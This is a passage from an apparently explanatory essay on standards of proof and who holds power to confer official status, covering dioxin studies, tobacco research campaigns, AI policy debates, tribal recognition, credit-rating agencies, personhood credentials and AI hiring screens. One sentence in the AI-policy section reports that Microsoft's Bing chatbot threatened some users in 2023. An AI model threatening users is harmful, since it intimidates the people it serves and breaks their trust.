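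The formula assumes that a restriction prevents the whole harm, that both costs can be measured on one scale, and that the regulator decides once. Waiting may be best if a decisive study is due next year and the harm doesn't build up in the meantime. A milder measure, such as a warning label, has a smaller *F* and so needs less proof than a ban.

Statistical significance at the 5% level, the usual test in research papers, is also easy to confuse with 95% certainty. The test limits how often a harmless substance will look harmful by chance. It does not give the probability that a particular substance is harmful. Suppose that researchers test 200 chemicals, of which 100 are harmful, and that their studies are small enough to miss half of the real harms. They get significant results for 50 harmful chemicals and 5 harmless ones. Of the 145 chemicals without significant results, 50 are harmful,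 so each still has a 34% chance of being harmful. If a missed harm is nine times worse than a needless ban, the regulator should ban these chemicals too.

### Can scientists leave the costs to others?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot just estimate *p* and leave *F* and *M* to officials and voters, as the formula seems to suggest. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Since no amount of evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner wrote that we should want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that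 it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term from Carl Hempel. In a 1956 reply to Rudner, Richard Jeffrey said scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others act on that probability. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor vaccinating children needs more assurance than a vet vaccinating monkeys, so a scientist who declares the batch safe cannot serve them both. Both can use the probability that it is safe.

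Rudner anticipated this objection. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and so has still made a value judgment. This reply is unconvincing, because a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is expressing how confident she is, and she doesn't need to first accept a hypothesis about her own confidence.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Advisers have to report their findings in terms that officials can use. If an adviser thinks a risk is between 5% and 30%, but has to report it as either "low" or "moderate", she must choose whether to err towards understating or overstating it.

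Jeffrey's proposal also assumes that the probability comes from data that involved no such choices. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argues that scientists take inductive risks much earlier, when they choose a method, classify what they observe and interpret the results. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and examined their livers for tumours. American regulators relied heavily on the study to set limits for dioxin.

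Pathologists have classified the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The Dow team did the first reading, and a pathologist did another for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980. In 1990 the paper industry, whose mills released dioxin, paid seven pathologists to do a third. They could not agree on many of the slides, so they classified those by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after this reading.

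A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, and one who calls them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally keep such habits from distorting the comparison between groups, but it could not here because most of the doubtful growths were in rats on the two higher doses, whose livers also showed obvious signs of poisoning.

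The changing counts do not prove that anybody's interests influenced them. Toxicologists had revised their categories for rat liver growths in the mid-1980s, so the industry had a scientific reason to ask for a new reading. But an official who receives only a final probability cannot see how the doubtful slides were counted. Scientists could partly solve this by calculating the risk under each reading and publishing the range. That is feasible for three readings of one set of slides, but harder for a large study, which involves hundreds of small choices.

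Douglas argues that values can help scientists decide how much evidence to require or which way to lean in a doubtful case, but that wanting dioxin to be safe is not evidence that it is.

### Four levers

Changing the threshold is one of four ways to alter a decision without changing the facts. Another is changing who bears the burden of proof, and therefore who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being harmful and the law requires 90% certainty. If the government must prove harm, it fails, and the product can be sold. If the seller must prove safety, the seller also fails, because the product is only 70% likely to be safe, so the product cannot be sold.

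If the side with the burden of proof must be 90% certain of its claim, it loses whenever the chance of harm is between 10% and 90%, because neither side could meet that standard. If it only had to show that its claim was more likely than not, the burden would matter only when the evidence was evenly balanced. Under American law, the maker of a new drug bears the burden, but since 1994 the government has generally had to show that a dietary supplement is unsafe.

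A third way to influence the outcome is to decide what kinds of evidence count. Randomized trials are the best evidence that a medicine works, but no ethics committee would let researchers give people a suspected poison to see whether they develop cancer. A rule that accepted only randomized trials would make the harm impossible to prove, however low the required level of proof. Researchers can test the substance on animals instead, but someone must then decide how far the results in rats apply to people.

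The fourth lever is control over who can produce evidence. Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study of 200 rats, with 50 at each dose. That is too few per dose to detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. A company can pay for such a study more easily than a residents' group can. In a chapter on how tobacco companies manipulated research, the European Environment Agency observes that sponsoring, publishing and criticizing research are expensive, so industry is likely to do more of each than public health groups. It adds that examples of manipulation by industry may also be more common because some of its internal documents have become public.

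Sometimes the party under scrutiny controls the only useful evidence, as when outside researchers need a company's permission to test its AI model. The burden of proof can also fall on the party least able to meet it, as when a Native American tribe must document its own history to win federal recognition.

### Second-hand smoke and "good epidemiology"

In the 1990s the tobacco company Philip Morris tried to use the third lever. EPA's *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (1992) had concluded that breathing other people's smoke causes about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers. The estimate rested on a small relative risk, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. Across the American studies, women who had never smoked but were married to smokers had about 1.19 times the lung cancer risk of those married to nonsmokers.

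Small relative risks can still mean many deaths. Suppose a disease normally strikes 10 in every 100,000 people a year, and 50 million people breathe a pollutant that multiplies their risk by 1.19. The pollutant causes 950 extra cases a year. If scientists refused to draw conclusions from any relative risk of 2 or less, they would not blame a pollutant that caused as many as 5,000 extra cases a year in this population.

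*Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) used the tobacco industry's internal documents to reconstruct a campaign for much the same rule. According to *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001), from the University of California, San Francisco, where Glantz was a professor and Ong a medical student, Philip Morris helped to set up The Advancement for Sound Science Coalition, which was meant to look like an independent movement of scientists and policymakers. In Europe, the company promoted a code called "Good Epidemiology Practices". The Chemical Manufacturers Association had drafted the original, and Philip Morris modified it to set a minimum relative risk higher than the one scientists had found for second-hand smoke. The documents connected Philip Morris to all of the seemingly independent seminars on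 the code held between 1994 and 2000 in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China.

A minimum relative risk is more useful to an industry than a demand for greater certainty, because a large enough study can eventually meet a demand for certainty. If the minimum is 2 and the true relative risk is 1.2, more data will only confirm that the risk is below the minimum, and the rule will always exclude it.

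The company was particularly worried about a European study by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization. The results, published in 1998, showed a relative risk of 1.16 for people married to smokers. The documents are strong evidence of what Philip Morris wanted, but weaker evidence of what it achieved. American and European regulators do not seem to have adopted the proposed minimum, and in 2002 the agency's experts concluded that second-hand smoke causes cancer.

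The proposal reflected a legitimate scientific concern, whatever the company's motives. A relative risk of 1.19 could come from another difference between the two groups. Smokers' wives might, for instance, have poorer diets, or have smoked in the past and denied it. EPA's *Setting the Record Straight* (1994), a defence of the report, replied that the conclusion did not depend on one small number. Of the 30 studies from eight countries, 24 found a higher risk among smokers' wives, although only nine of those were statistically significant. All 14 studies that looked for a trend found that the risk rose with exposure, and the trend was significant in ten. The pattern also appeared in Japan, where people ate little fat, which made diet a less likely explanation.

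Enough studies agreed to make chance an unlikely explanation, but a bias common to all of them could have produced the same agreement. The trend with exposure and the Japanese results are therefore the stronger part of the EPA's answer. A fixed minimum for relative risk would have excluded this kind of evidence.

Critics accused the EPA of adjusting the threshold for statistical significance when it assessed whether second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. The agency had used a one-tailed test, which checks only for an increase in risk and corresponds to a 90% confidence interval instead of the more familiar 95%. This made it easier for a result to count as significant. The EPA replied that smoking was already known to cause lung cancer, so nobody expected second-hand smoke to prevent it. It also said it had used 90% intervals for radon, dioxin and other substances.

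In 1998 a federal judge vacated several chapters of the report. EPA appealed, describing the ruling as largely procedural, though the judge had also criticized the agency's statistics. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2002 because the report did not itself regulate anyone, so the courts could not review it. Meanwhile, cities and employers had cited the report when they restricted smoking. The tobacco companies were therefore losing customers because of a scientific classification they could not challenge in court.

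### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Legislators and researchers disagree about how much proof should come before AI regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Several members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, saying there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

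That year *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies against it. Others on this side make more specific demands. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wants regulators to establish first how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of the danger from AI that matches human abilities in general, because there are no past cases to check them against.

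If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can put a trustworthy *p* into the formula. But a government must still choose between acting and leaving the technology alone, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a demand for strong evidence can prevent anyone from gathering it. Companies hold much of the information the public would need, and they have reason to keep it quiet. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers commonly advise businesses not to put known dangers in writing, because a plaintiff could use the documents in court. Some harms also give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it broke up in 1986. Even a craft with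 a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine flights safely about 39% of the time.

Casper and colleagues' remedy depends on distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as where they deploy them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing information and cost little.

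The formula partly supports them, because a rule that imposes little burden has a low *F*. Suppose that registering a model imposes a burden of 1 unit and the model might do 1,000 units of harm. If registration prevented all of that harm, it would be worth requiring whenever the probability of harm was above about 0.1%. But registration by itself prevents very little. If it prevented only 1% of the harm, *M* would fall to 10 and the threshold would rise to about 9%. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the dangers of AI, but that risk should be compared with the part of those dangers that the paperwork would remove.

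They also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' calls for more research, and report that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry affiliations. The article's website later acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Readers deserved to know about the affiliations, but they do not make the argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because the EPA had 30 studies of people who had breathed second-hand smoke by 1993, while supporters of SB 1047 had to rely mainly on forecasts for the worst harms they wanted to prevent.

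The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, since the demand for a high standard applied only to highly committal policies. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science in 2025, Bommasani and a larger group argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as respond to it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) presented similar ideas to Newsom in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and that September he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The remaining dispute is mostly about which policies are too committal to adopt without strong evidence, and how strong that evidence must be.

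### Power to restrict on suspicion

Lowering the threshold of proof gives power to whoever is allowed to act on a suspicion. If a 10% chance of harm is enough to act on, nine out of ten cases that only just qualify will be harmless. Acting may still be reasonable if it avoids a serious harm, but the people restricted will usually have done nothing dangerous. If far more cases qualify than officials can pursue, they also choose whom to pursue, and they can justify almost any choice.

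Casper and colleagues also consider the objection that information gathered under process rules could lead to heavier regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. This reply is reasonable for rules that apply to every developer, but less reassuring if an official can use one company's incident reports against it and ignore another's.

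Private parties can hold this kind of power too. Under a 1998 American copyright law, a website that hosts other people's material can protect itself from liability by promptly removing anything that a copyright owner says is infringing. The owner needs only a good-faith belief, and no court has to examine the claim first. The person who posted the material can object, but the site must then wait at least ten business days before restoring it to keep its protection. In October 2008, weeks before the presidential election, John McCain's campaign complained that YouTube had taken down several of its videos after broadcasters claimed copyright in short news clips. The campaign believed its use of the clips was lawful, but a ten-business-day wait could have kept a video offline for much of the remaining race.

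## What does the power to recognise or refuse recognition consist of?

The Mashpee Wampanoag of Cape Cod sued for land their ancestors had lost, a claim that only a tribe could bring. In January 1978 a federal jury in Boston found that they had been a tribe in 1834 and 1842 but not in 1790, 1869, 1870 or 1976, so the suit failed. In 2007 the Department of the Interior reviewed the same community's history and concluded that it had been a tribe throughout. That decision, unlike the jury's findings, gave the Mashpee a government-to-government relationship with the United States.

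The jury and the Department used different definitions and considered different evidence. But however strong the evidence was, the Mashpee could not be a tribe in federal law until somebody with the authority to decide accepted it.

### Facts that depend on acceptance

The American philosopher John Searle tried to explain how such a decision can change what people may do. In *Social Ontology* (2006), he imagines a community that builds a wall around its homes. Over the years the wall crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over, but people still treat the line as a boundary. The stones now work as a barrier only because people accept that they have a certain status. Searle calls a function that depends on this kind of acceptance a status function.

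Status functions follow the rule "X counts as Y in context C". A printed piece of paper (X) counts as twenty dollars (Y) in the United States (C). Its value depends on what people in general accept, not on its chemistry or any one person's opinion, so a shopper who thinks the note in her purse is worthless is wrong.

A status matters because it carries rights, duties, permissions and the like, which Searle calls deontic powers. These powers give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. For example, a driver with a parking ticket has a reason to pay it even if she would rather not.

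A person's or a field's status is not visible, so people rely on indicators such as passports, uniforms and title deeds. Searle borrows an example from the economist Hernando de Soto, who studied people in countries such as Egypt who own land but have no deeds. Their neighbours accept that the land is theirs, but a bank will not lend against it without official proof. An office that withholds a document can therefore remove much of the value of a right that nobody nearby disputes.

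### Official naming

Searle writes about what "we" accept, which leaves open whose acceptance counts when people disagree. Bourdieu, who developed the idea of symbolic power, concentrated on that question. Anyone can call a neighbour a genius or a fraud, but the neighbour can dispute it. A judge who declares somebody bankrupt, or a registrar who declares two people married, speaks for the state, and everyone else is bound by the result whether they agree or not.

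Bourdieu also asked who certifies the people who issue certificates. A sick note excuses a worker because a doctor signed it. The doctor's signature counts because a board licensed her, and the board's decision counts because a legislature created it. In a modern country the chain usually ends with the state, which Bourdieu compared to a central bank that guarantees everybody else's titles. No higher body certifies the state. In Bourdieu's example, a president differs from a madman who thinks he is Napoleon because other people accept the president's claim.

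Searle agrees with Bourdieu that people who control a society's categories have a great deal of power, but complains that Bourdieu took language for granted. Searle argues that without words or symbols to represent a status, there would be no status for anyone to control. This is a fair criticism of Bourdieu's starting point, but it concerns what a status is, so it doesn't affect his account of the state, which explains who is in a position to grant one.

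### Recognizing a fact and conferring a status

A doctor who diagnoses a broken leg recognises a fact, because the leg is broken whether or not she reads the X-ray correctly. A registrar who marries a couple confers a status they did not have before the ceremony. Many official acts do both. A court that finds a defendant guilty makes him a convict and also asserts that he committed the crime. If he did not, the assertion is false, but he remains a convict until a court overturns the verdict.

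Federal rules on tribes combine the two in the same way. The title of the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Procedures for Establishing That an American Indian Group Exists* (1994) suggests that officials merely find out whether a tribe exists. The current regulation, the eCFR's *Procedures for Federal Acknowledgment of Indian Tribes* (2015), defines a "tribe" as any Indian tribe, band, nation, pueblo, village or community, and a "federally recognized Indian tribe" as one on the Department of the Interior's list. A tribe can therefore exist without the Department, but it is federally recognized only if the Department lists it.

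The Department of the Interior must refuse to recognise a group if Congress has ended or forbidden a federal relationship with it, however much evidence the group has of its history. Congress ended its relationship with the Menominee of Wisconsin in 1961 and restored it in 1973. In between, the Menominee were still a community living mostly on the same land, but without federal recognition they lost federal services and their hospital closed.

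### How the United States acknowledges a tribe

The Department has run a formal process for unrecognized groups since 1978. A group that applies must meet seven criteria, which officials check in two phases.

| Criterion | What has to be shown | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Governing document | A constitution, or a written account of how the group governs itself and admits members | First |
| Descent | Members descend from an Indian tribe that existed before 1900 | First |
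| Membership | Most members do not belong to a recognized tribe, with some exceptions | First |
| No termination | Congress has not ended or forbidden the federal relationship (the Department researches this itself) | First |
| Identification | Outsiders, or the group itself, have identified it as Indian since 1900 | Second |
| Community | Members have formed a distinct community since 1900 | Second |
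| Political authority | The group has influenced its members or represented them, independently of any other tribe, since 1900 | Second |

A group that can prove the federal government acknowledged it before, for instance by a treaty, has an easier test, because it needs to show that it is a distinct community now but not that it was one in the past.

Officials must accept that a group meets a criterion if the evidence makes the facts reasonably likely, and they may not insist on conclusive proof. A group can show that it was a community through records of marriages, shared work or ceremonies, and it can use its internal quarrels as evidence of political life. If at least half of its members were married to one another at a given date, that alone meets both the community and the political criteria for that date.

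But the group has to meet this threshold for more than a century of its history, and much of the best evidence comes from people who treated its members badly. Discrimination by outsiders counts as evidence of a distinct community, as do records of children whom officials placed in Indian boarding schools. Governments also damaged the evidence. From 1924, Virginia's registrar of vital statistics, Walter Plecker, had Indians recorded as "colored" on birth certificates, which left their descendants with papers that contradicted their claims to be Indian. Congress eventually recognised six Virginia tribes in 2018. Under the rules, officials must make allowance for periods with little evidence, but they decide how much allowance to make.

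The petition must include a narrative, with citations, explaining how the group meets each criterion. The group must also supply a list of every known member, with full names, birth dates and home addresses, as well as all available earlier lists and an account of how they were compiled. The Department offers advice but will not do the research, so a group usually needs historians, genealogists and lawyers.

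Once a petition arrives, the Department has 60 days to publish it. Anyone may comment for 120 days, and the group has 90 days to answer. Each phase of the review may take six months, and after a favourable proposed finding there are another 120 days for comments. If nobody submits evidence against the finding, recognition follows automatically. The process takes about 25 months if every stage runs to its limit. It can take longer, because the time limits pause whenever the Department is waiting for the group, and a petition may wait in a queue before the review begins.

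Actual waits have been far longer. The Shinnecock of Long Island applied in 1978 and gained recognition in 2010. In 2001, the government's auditors thought petitions already awaiting review could take 15 years to resolve. The Department's 2015 reform, *Federal Acknowledgment of American Indian Tribes*, introduced the two phases partly to speed up decisions.

By early 2025 the Department had accepted 18 petitions and refused 34. Most of the roughly 575 recognized tribes never went through the process, because treaties, statutes or earlier dealings with the government had already established their status. Nobody has an independent count of how many petitioners were really tribes, so a refusal rate of about two-thirds doesn't show that officials are too strict.

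A group refused federal recognition cannot have the federal government hold land in trust for it, run a casino under federal Indian gaming law or get care for its members from the Indian Health Service. Museums have no general duty under federal law to return its ancestors' remains. Refusal can also restrict religious practice. In 2006 a federal agent at a powwow in Texas confiscated eagle feathers from Robert Soto, a pastor and member of the Lipan Apache Tribe, because federal permits for such feathers were available only to members of recognized tribes. He recovered them after years in court.

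A group can dispute a negative finding before an administrative law judge, but the judge only makes a recommendation to the Assistant Secretary for Indian Affairs, who makes the final decision. A favourable decision can also be reversed. The Department announced in January 2001 that the Chinook of Washington State were a tribe, but reversed its decision in July 2002 after the neighbouring Quinault Nation challenged it. The 2015 rules permanently barred refused groups from petitioning again. Two federal courts found the reasons for the ban inadequate in 2020, and in January 2025 the Department created a process for refused groups to ask permission to submit a new petition.

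### Does seeking recognition strengthen the state?

Glen Coulthard, a political theorist and member of the Yellowknives Dene First Nation in Canada, thinks Indigenous peoples should be wary of seeking recognition from a colonial state. In *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014) he argues that when they ask for it, they accept the state's authority to say who they are. The state then grants recognition on terms that preserve its control of land and resources. Drawing on the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon, Coulthard adds that people who seek approval in this way may come to see themselves through the state's categories. He thinks Indigenous peoples should put their effort into rebuilding their own laws, economies and relationships with the land.

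The American rules give him some support. Recognition places a tribe under the same congressional authority as every other recognized tribe, and Congress has used that authority to terminate tribes. A petitioning group must also reconstruct its past in terms officials accept, and a faction that breaks away from a recognized tribe or another petitioner faces an extra test.

The usual reply is that the status brings rights people can use, sometimes against the state itself. For example, the Department took 321 acres into trust for the Mashpee in 2015, then ordered the land out of trust in 2020. The tribe sued and won, and the Department confirmed the reservation in 2021. The Mashpee could not have had a reservation without recognition, though they had to defend it against the department that had recognized them.

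Coulthard's argument is most persuasive about Canadian land claims, where governments have often required a people to give up broad rights to land in return for narrower ones defined in a treaty. It is less persuasive about a group that would gain rights without surrendering any. Staying off the list would not free such a group from the authority of the United States, since its members must obey federal and state law anyway, and it would leave them with fewer legal means of resisting that authority. Coulthard's worry about how people come to see themselves is harder to assess, for the same reasons that Lukes's third dimension of power is hard to test.

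### How three companies gained official weight

A government can also give private companies the power to confer a status. Credit-rating agencies publish grades, from triple-A down to default, for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors once treated these grades as opinions. In 1936, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency barred banks from holding bonds rated below investment grade (Carrier Management, 2013), so a bond's grade began to determine who could buy it.

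In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, went further by changing its net capital rule to treat a bond as safer if a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" had rated it highly. The rule requires brokers to keep enough liquid assets to survive losses. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the SEC's staff decided that Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch qualified because people across the country already used their ratings. The SEC added four more agencies by 2000, but it never defined the term or explained how other agencies could qualify.

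Searle points out that statuses can build on one another, as when a sentence counts as a promise and the promise counts as a contract. Here, a vote by a committee of analysts, which was a private opinion, counted as a rating. A high rating from a designated agency counted as evidence of safety, and under federal law a bond with that evidence counted for more toward a broker's capital.

In 2006, Congress replaced the informal designation of credit rating agencies with a registration system, but forbade the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. An SEC staff report (2025) says that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that investors must judge the ratings for themselves.

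### Failure without loss of status

Investors relied heavily on triple-A ratings in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bought thousands of home loans, pooled them and sold claims on the pool in layers. The top layer was paid first, so if it made up 80% of the pool, its owners lost money only once losses passed 20% of the pool. Agencies rated most top layers triple-A, even when the borrowers had poor credit, assuming that large numbers of them would not default at once. Then house prices fell across the country, and large numbers of borrowers defaulted at the same time.

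The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. It held all three large rating agencies partly responsible for the crisis.

The companies that issue securities usually pay for the ratings. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* cites press reports that complex products of this type brought in 53% of Moody's revenue by early 2007. An agency that was too strict risked losing the work to a rival, which gave the agencies a motive to be generous. But issuers had been paying since the 1970s without a failure on this scale, so payment can't be the whole explanation. The agencies' models were also wrong about house prices, as were many investors who had no fee at stake.

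S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay nearly $864 million. Both kept their official status. According to the SEC's staff report, the three agencies' share of all outstanding ratings was 98.8% in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023.

That second figure somewhat overstates their hold. More than three-quarters of outstanding ratings are on government securities, where S&P and Moody's dominate. Excluding those, the three agencies have about 79% of outstanding ratings. Their worst failure was in mortgage-backed securities, and in the first half of 2024 two smaller agencies, DBRS and KBRA, rated 46% and 42.5% of new American issues by value (one security can have several ratings). Still, the three large agencies took 91.9% of the industry's revenue in 2023.

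The three agencies have survived partly because official rules rely on their ratings. In 2009 a Federal Reserve emergency programme lent against asset-backed securities only if they had top grades from two major agencies, at first chosen from these three. Insurance regulators still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. But in 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove ratings from their regulations, and the SEC took them out of the net capital rule at the end of 2013. If the three had survived mainly because of such rules, they should have lost much more business afterwards than they did.

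By then private contracts had replaced much of the law's role in requiring ratings from these agencies. The SEC's staff found that many pension plans, endowments and fund managers name the big three in their guidelines, and that some bond indexes admit only securities rated by particular agencies. Open Banker, an opinion newsletter that favours reform, cites CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, which accepts only the big three's ratings in several of its investment programmes.

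Suppose a company wants to borrow $500 million, and a new agency offers to rate the bond for $300,000 less than Moody's would charge. If some funds can't buy the bond without a rating from one of the big three, and the weaker demand raises the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, the company would pay an extra $500,000 a year. It will choose Moody's even if it thinks the new agency is better. The agencies' failure in 2008 didn't change this, because all three failed together and investors had no established rival to name in their guidelines instead.

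A new agency also has trouble getting registered. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026), an agency that wants registration for an additional type of security must supply statements from at least two large investors who have used its ratings for the previous three years. It therefore has to find customers for its ratings before they have official status.

The order concerned Egan-Jones, a small agency that says investors pay for most of its ratings. In 2013 it became the first agency to lose part of its official status, according to *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC*. The SEC had accused it of lying on its application to rate asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones applied again in 2025. The SEC refused in August 2026 because the new application contained inaccurate information, according to *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones'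 Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* (Corso, 2026). Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it expected to resolve the concerns and that its registrations to rate banks, insurers and other companies were unaffected.

The contrast between the SEC's treatment of Egan-Jones and of the large agencies reflects how the law is written. It does not show that the SEC tolerates bad ratings from large agencies and punishes good ones from small agencies. A false application is serious, easy to prove and clearly within the SEC's authority, and the SEC also questioned whether Egan-Jones had the resources to rate properly. Since 2010 the SEC has also been able to suspend an agency for a type of security if the agency lacks the resources to rate with integrity, and it may count years of inaccuracy as evidence. Such a lack is much harder to prove than a false application, particularly for an agency with more than a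 thousand analysts.

### Proving that one is a person

Because software can now write and talk like a person, websites have a practical reason to ask users to prove that they are human. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that shows a website that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities.

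The design requires that an issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one credential, and that nobody can use the credential to trace what its holder does online. When someone joins a website, her device combines a secret number with the site's name to produce a code. The code is the same whenever she returns, so the site can enforce a ban, but it is different for each site, so two sites cannot compare codes to find out that they have the same user.

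Adler and colleagues prefer several credential issuers to one, because a sole issuer would have too much power. But if there are five issuers, one person may be able to collect five credentials, so a site that wants strictly one account per person will prefer a single issuer.

The largest system close to this design is World ID, launched in 2023 by a company that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. The company scans people's irises with a metal sphere, checks that they have not enrolled before and gives them a credential to keep on their phones. It reported about 12 million verified people by mid-2025. Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting data in 2024, and Brazil's stopped it from paying people for scans in 2025. Governments are also building their own systems. By the end of 2026, every European Union country must offer its residents a digital identity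 wallet that can prove a single fact, such as the holder's age, without disclosing a name.

A credential only records that someone is a person, which is true without it. But if enough websites ask for the credential, people without one will be in the position of de Soto's landowners. Roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, by the World Bank's estimate, and an issuer that relies on government documents would miss them. Others have no smartphone, share one with their family, or have good reason to hide from the government that issues the credential. When the Indian state of Jharkhand required biometric checks for food rations, people who had not already registered an ID received less food, according to a randomized study by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar.

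To limit each person to one credential, the issuer must compare every newcomer with everybody already enrolled, and each comparison may produce a false match. If the chance of a false match were one in a trillion, then with 100 million people enrolled, about one newcomer in 10,000 would wrongly appear to be enrolled already. With a billion enrolled, it would be one in 1,000, so about 10,000 of the next 10 million applicants would be wrongly refused. People who join late would bear most of these errors. They are often poorer or live further from cities, and they would be applying when the credential had become hardest to do without.

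An issuer can correct such mistakes if it lets people appeal to a human or prove themselves in another way. Websites can also accept several kinds of proof. These remedies don't help much if they require the documents the person lacked in the first place.

### What ends recognition

A body that recognizes others is easiest to remove when somebody above it can judge its work. American students can use federal aid only at colleges accredited by a body that the Department of Education has approved. One such body, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools, had accredited the for-profit chains Corinthian and ITT Tech, both of which collapsed amid accusations that they had misled students. The Department withdrew its approval of the council in 2016.

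Even then, removal took six years. A court found that the Department had overlooked evidence, a new education secretary restored the approval in 2018, and the Department finally withdrew it in 2022. Withdrawal also threatened students, whose colleges had 18 months to find another accreditor or lose federal aid. This is one way reliance protects an institution. The more people depend on its approval, the more harm officials do by removing its power to approve, and the more reason they have to tolerate poor work.

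For tribes, the higher authority is Congress, which can recognize a group that the Department has refused. The Little Shell Tribe of Montana applied in 1978. The Department refused it in 2009, and Congress recognized it by statute in 2019. In December 2025, Congress also granted full recognition by statute to the Lumbee of North Carolina, who had sought it since the nineteenth century. Small groups need political allies to use this second chance, and Congress is not bound by the seven criteria.

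Customers can end a firm's recognition without any official decision if they can switch to another firm. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron collapsed in 2001. Hundreds of companies left for the other four, many of them before a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August, and its clients did not return after the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005. The rating agencies' customers could not switch in this way in 2008.

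## What changes when AI systems do the evaluating?

The gatekeepers described so far, from FDA reviewers to rating committees, are people who read the evidence and reach a judgement. Many organizations now give part of that work to AI systems, which score, rank, filter or summarize people and their work before anyone decides. Hiring is the most familiar case. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, cite British survey evidence that 62% of companies use AI to hire.

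### From a goal to a rejection

Suppose an insurance company wants a claims analyst who will do the job well and stay for several years. It receives 400 applications, and its recruiters have time for 20 interviews. The company buys screening software that sends each résumé to a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, and prompts it to rate from 0 to 100 how well the applicant fits the job description. The twentieth-highest score is 82. A 53-year-old applicant with long experience scores 79, and that night she gets an email saying the company is pursuing other candidates.

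| Step | What happens | Who chooses | Who can see the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal to proxy | "Will do the job well and stay" becomes "fits the job description" | The software vendor and the company's personnel department | Both of them, while the applicant sees only the advertisement |
| Proxy to score | The model rates her fit at 79 | The model's developer, by training it, and the vendor, by writing its instructions | Recruiters see the number, but nobody fully understands how the model produced it |
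| Score to cut-off | The line falls at 82 | The company, by deciding how many people to interview | The recruiters |
| Cut-off to rejection | The software sends the email | The company, by letting it do so without a review | The applicant sees the result, but not her score or whether anyone read her résumé |

A badly chosen proxy can do serious harm even if software predicts it accurately. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted medical costs as a proxy for need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software ranked Black patients as less needy. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from about 18% to 47%. The researchers could find the problem only because they had both the scores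 and the patients' medical records.

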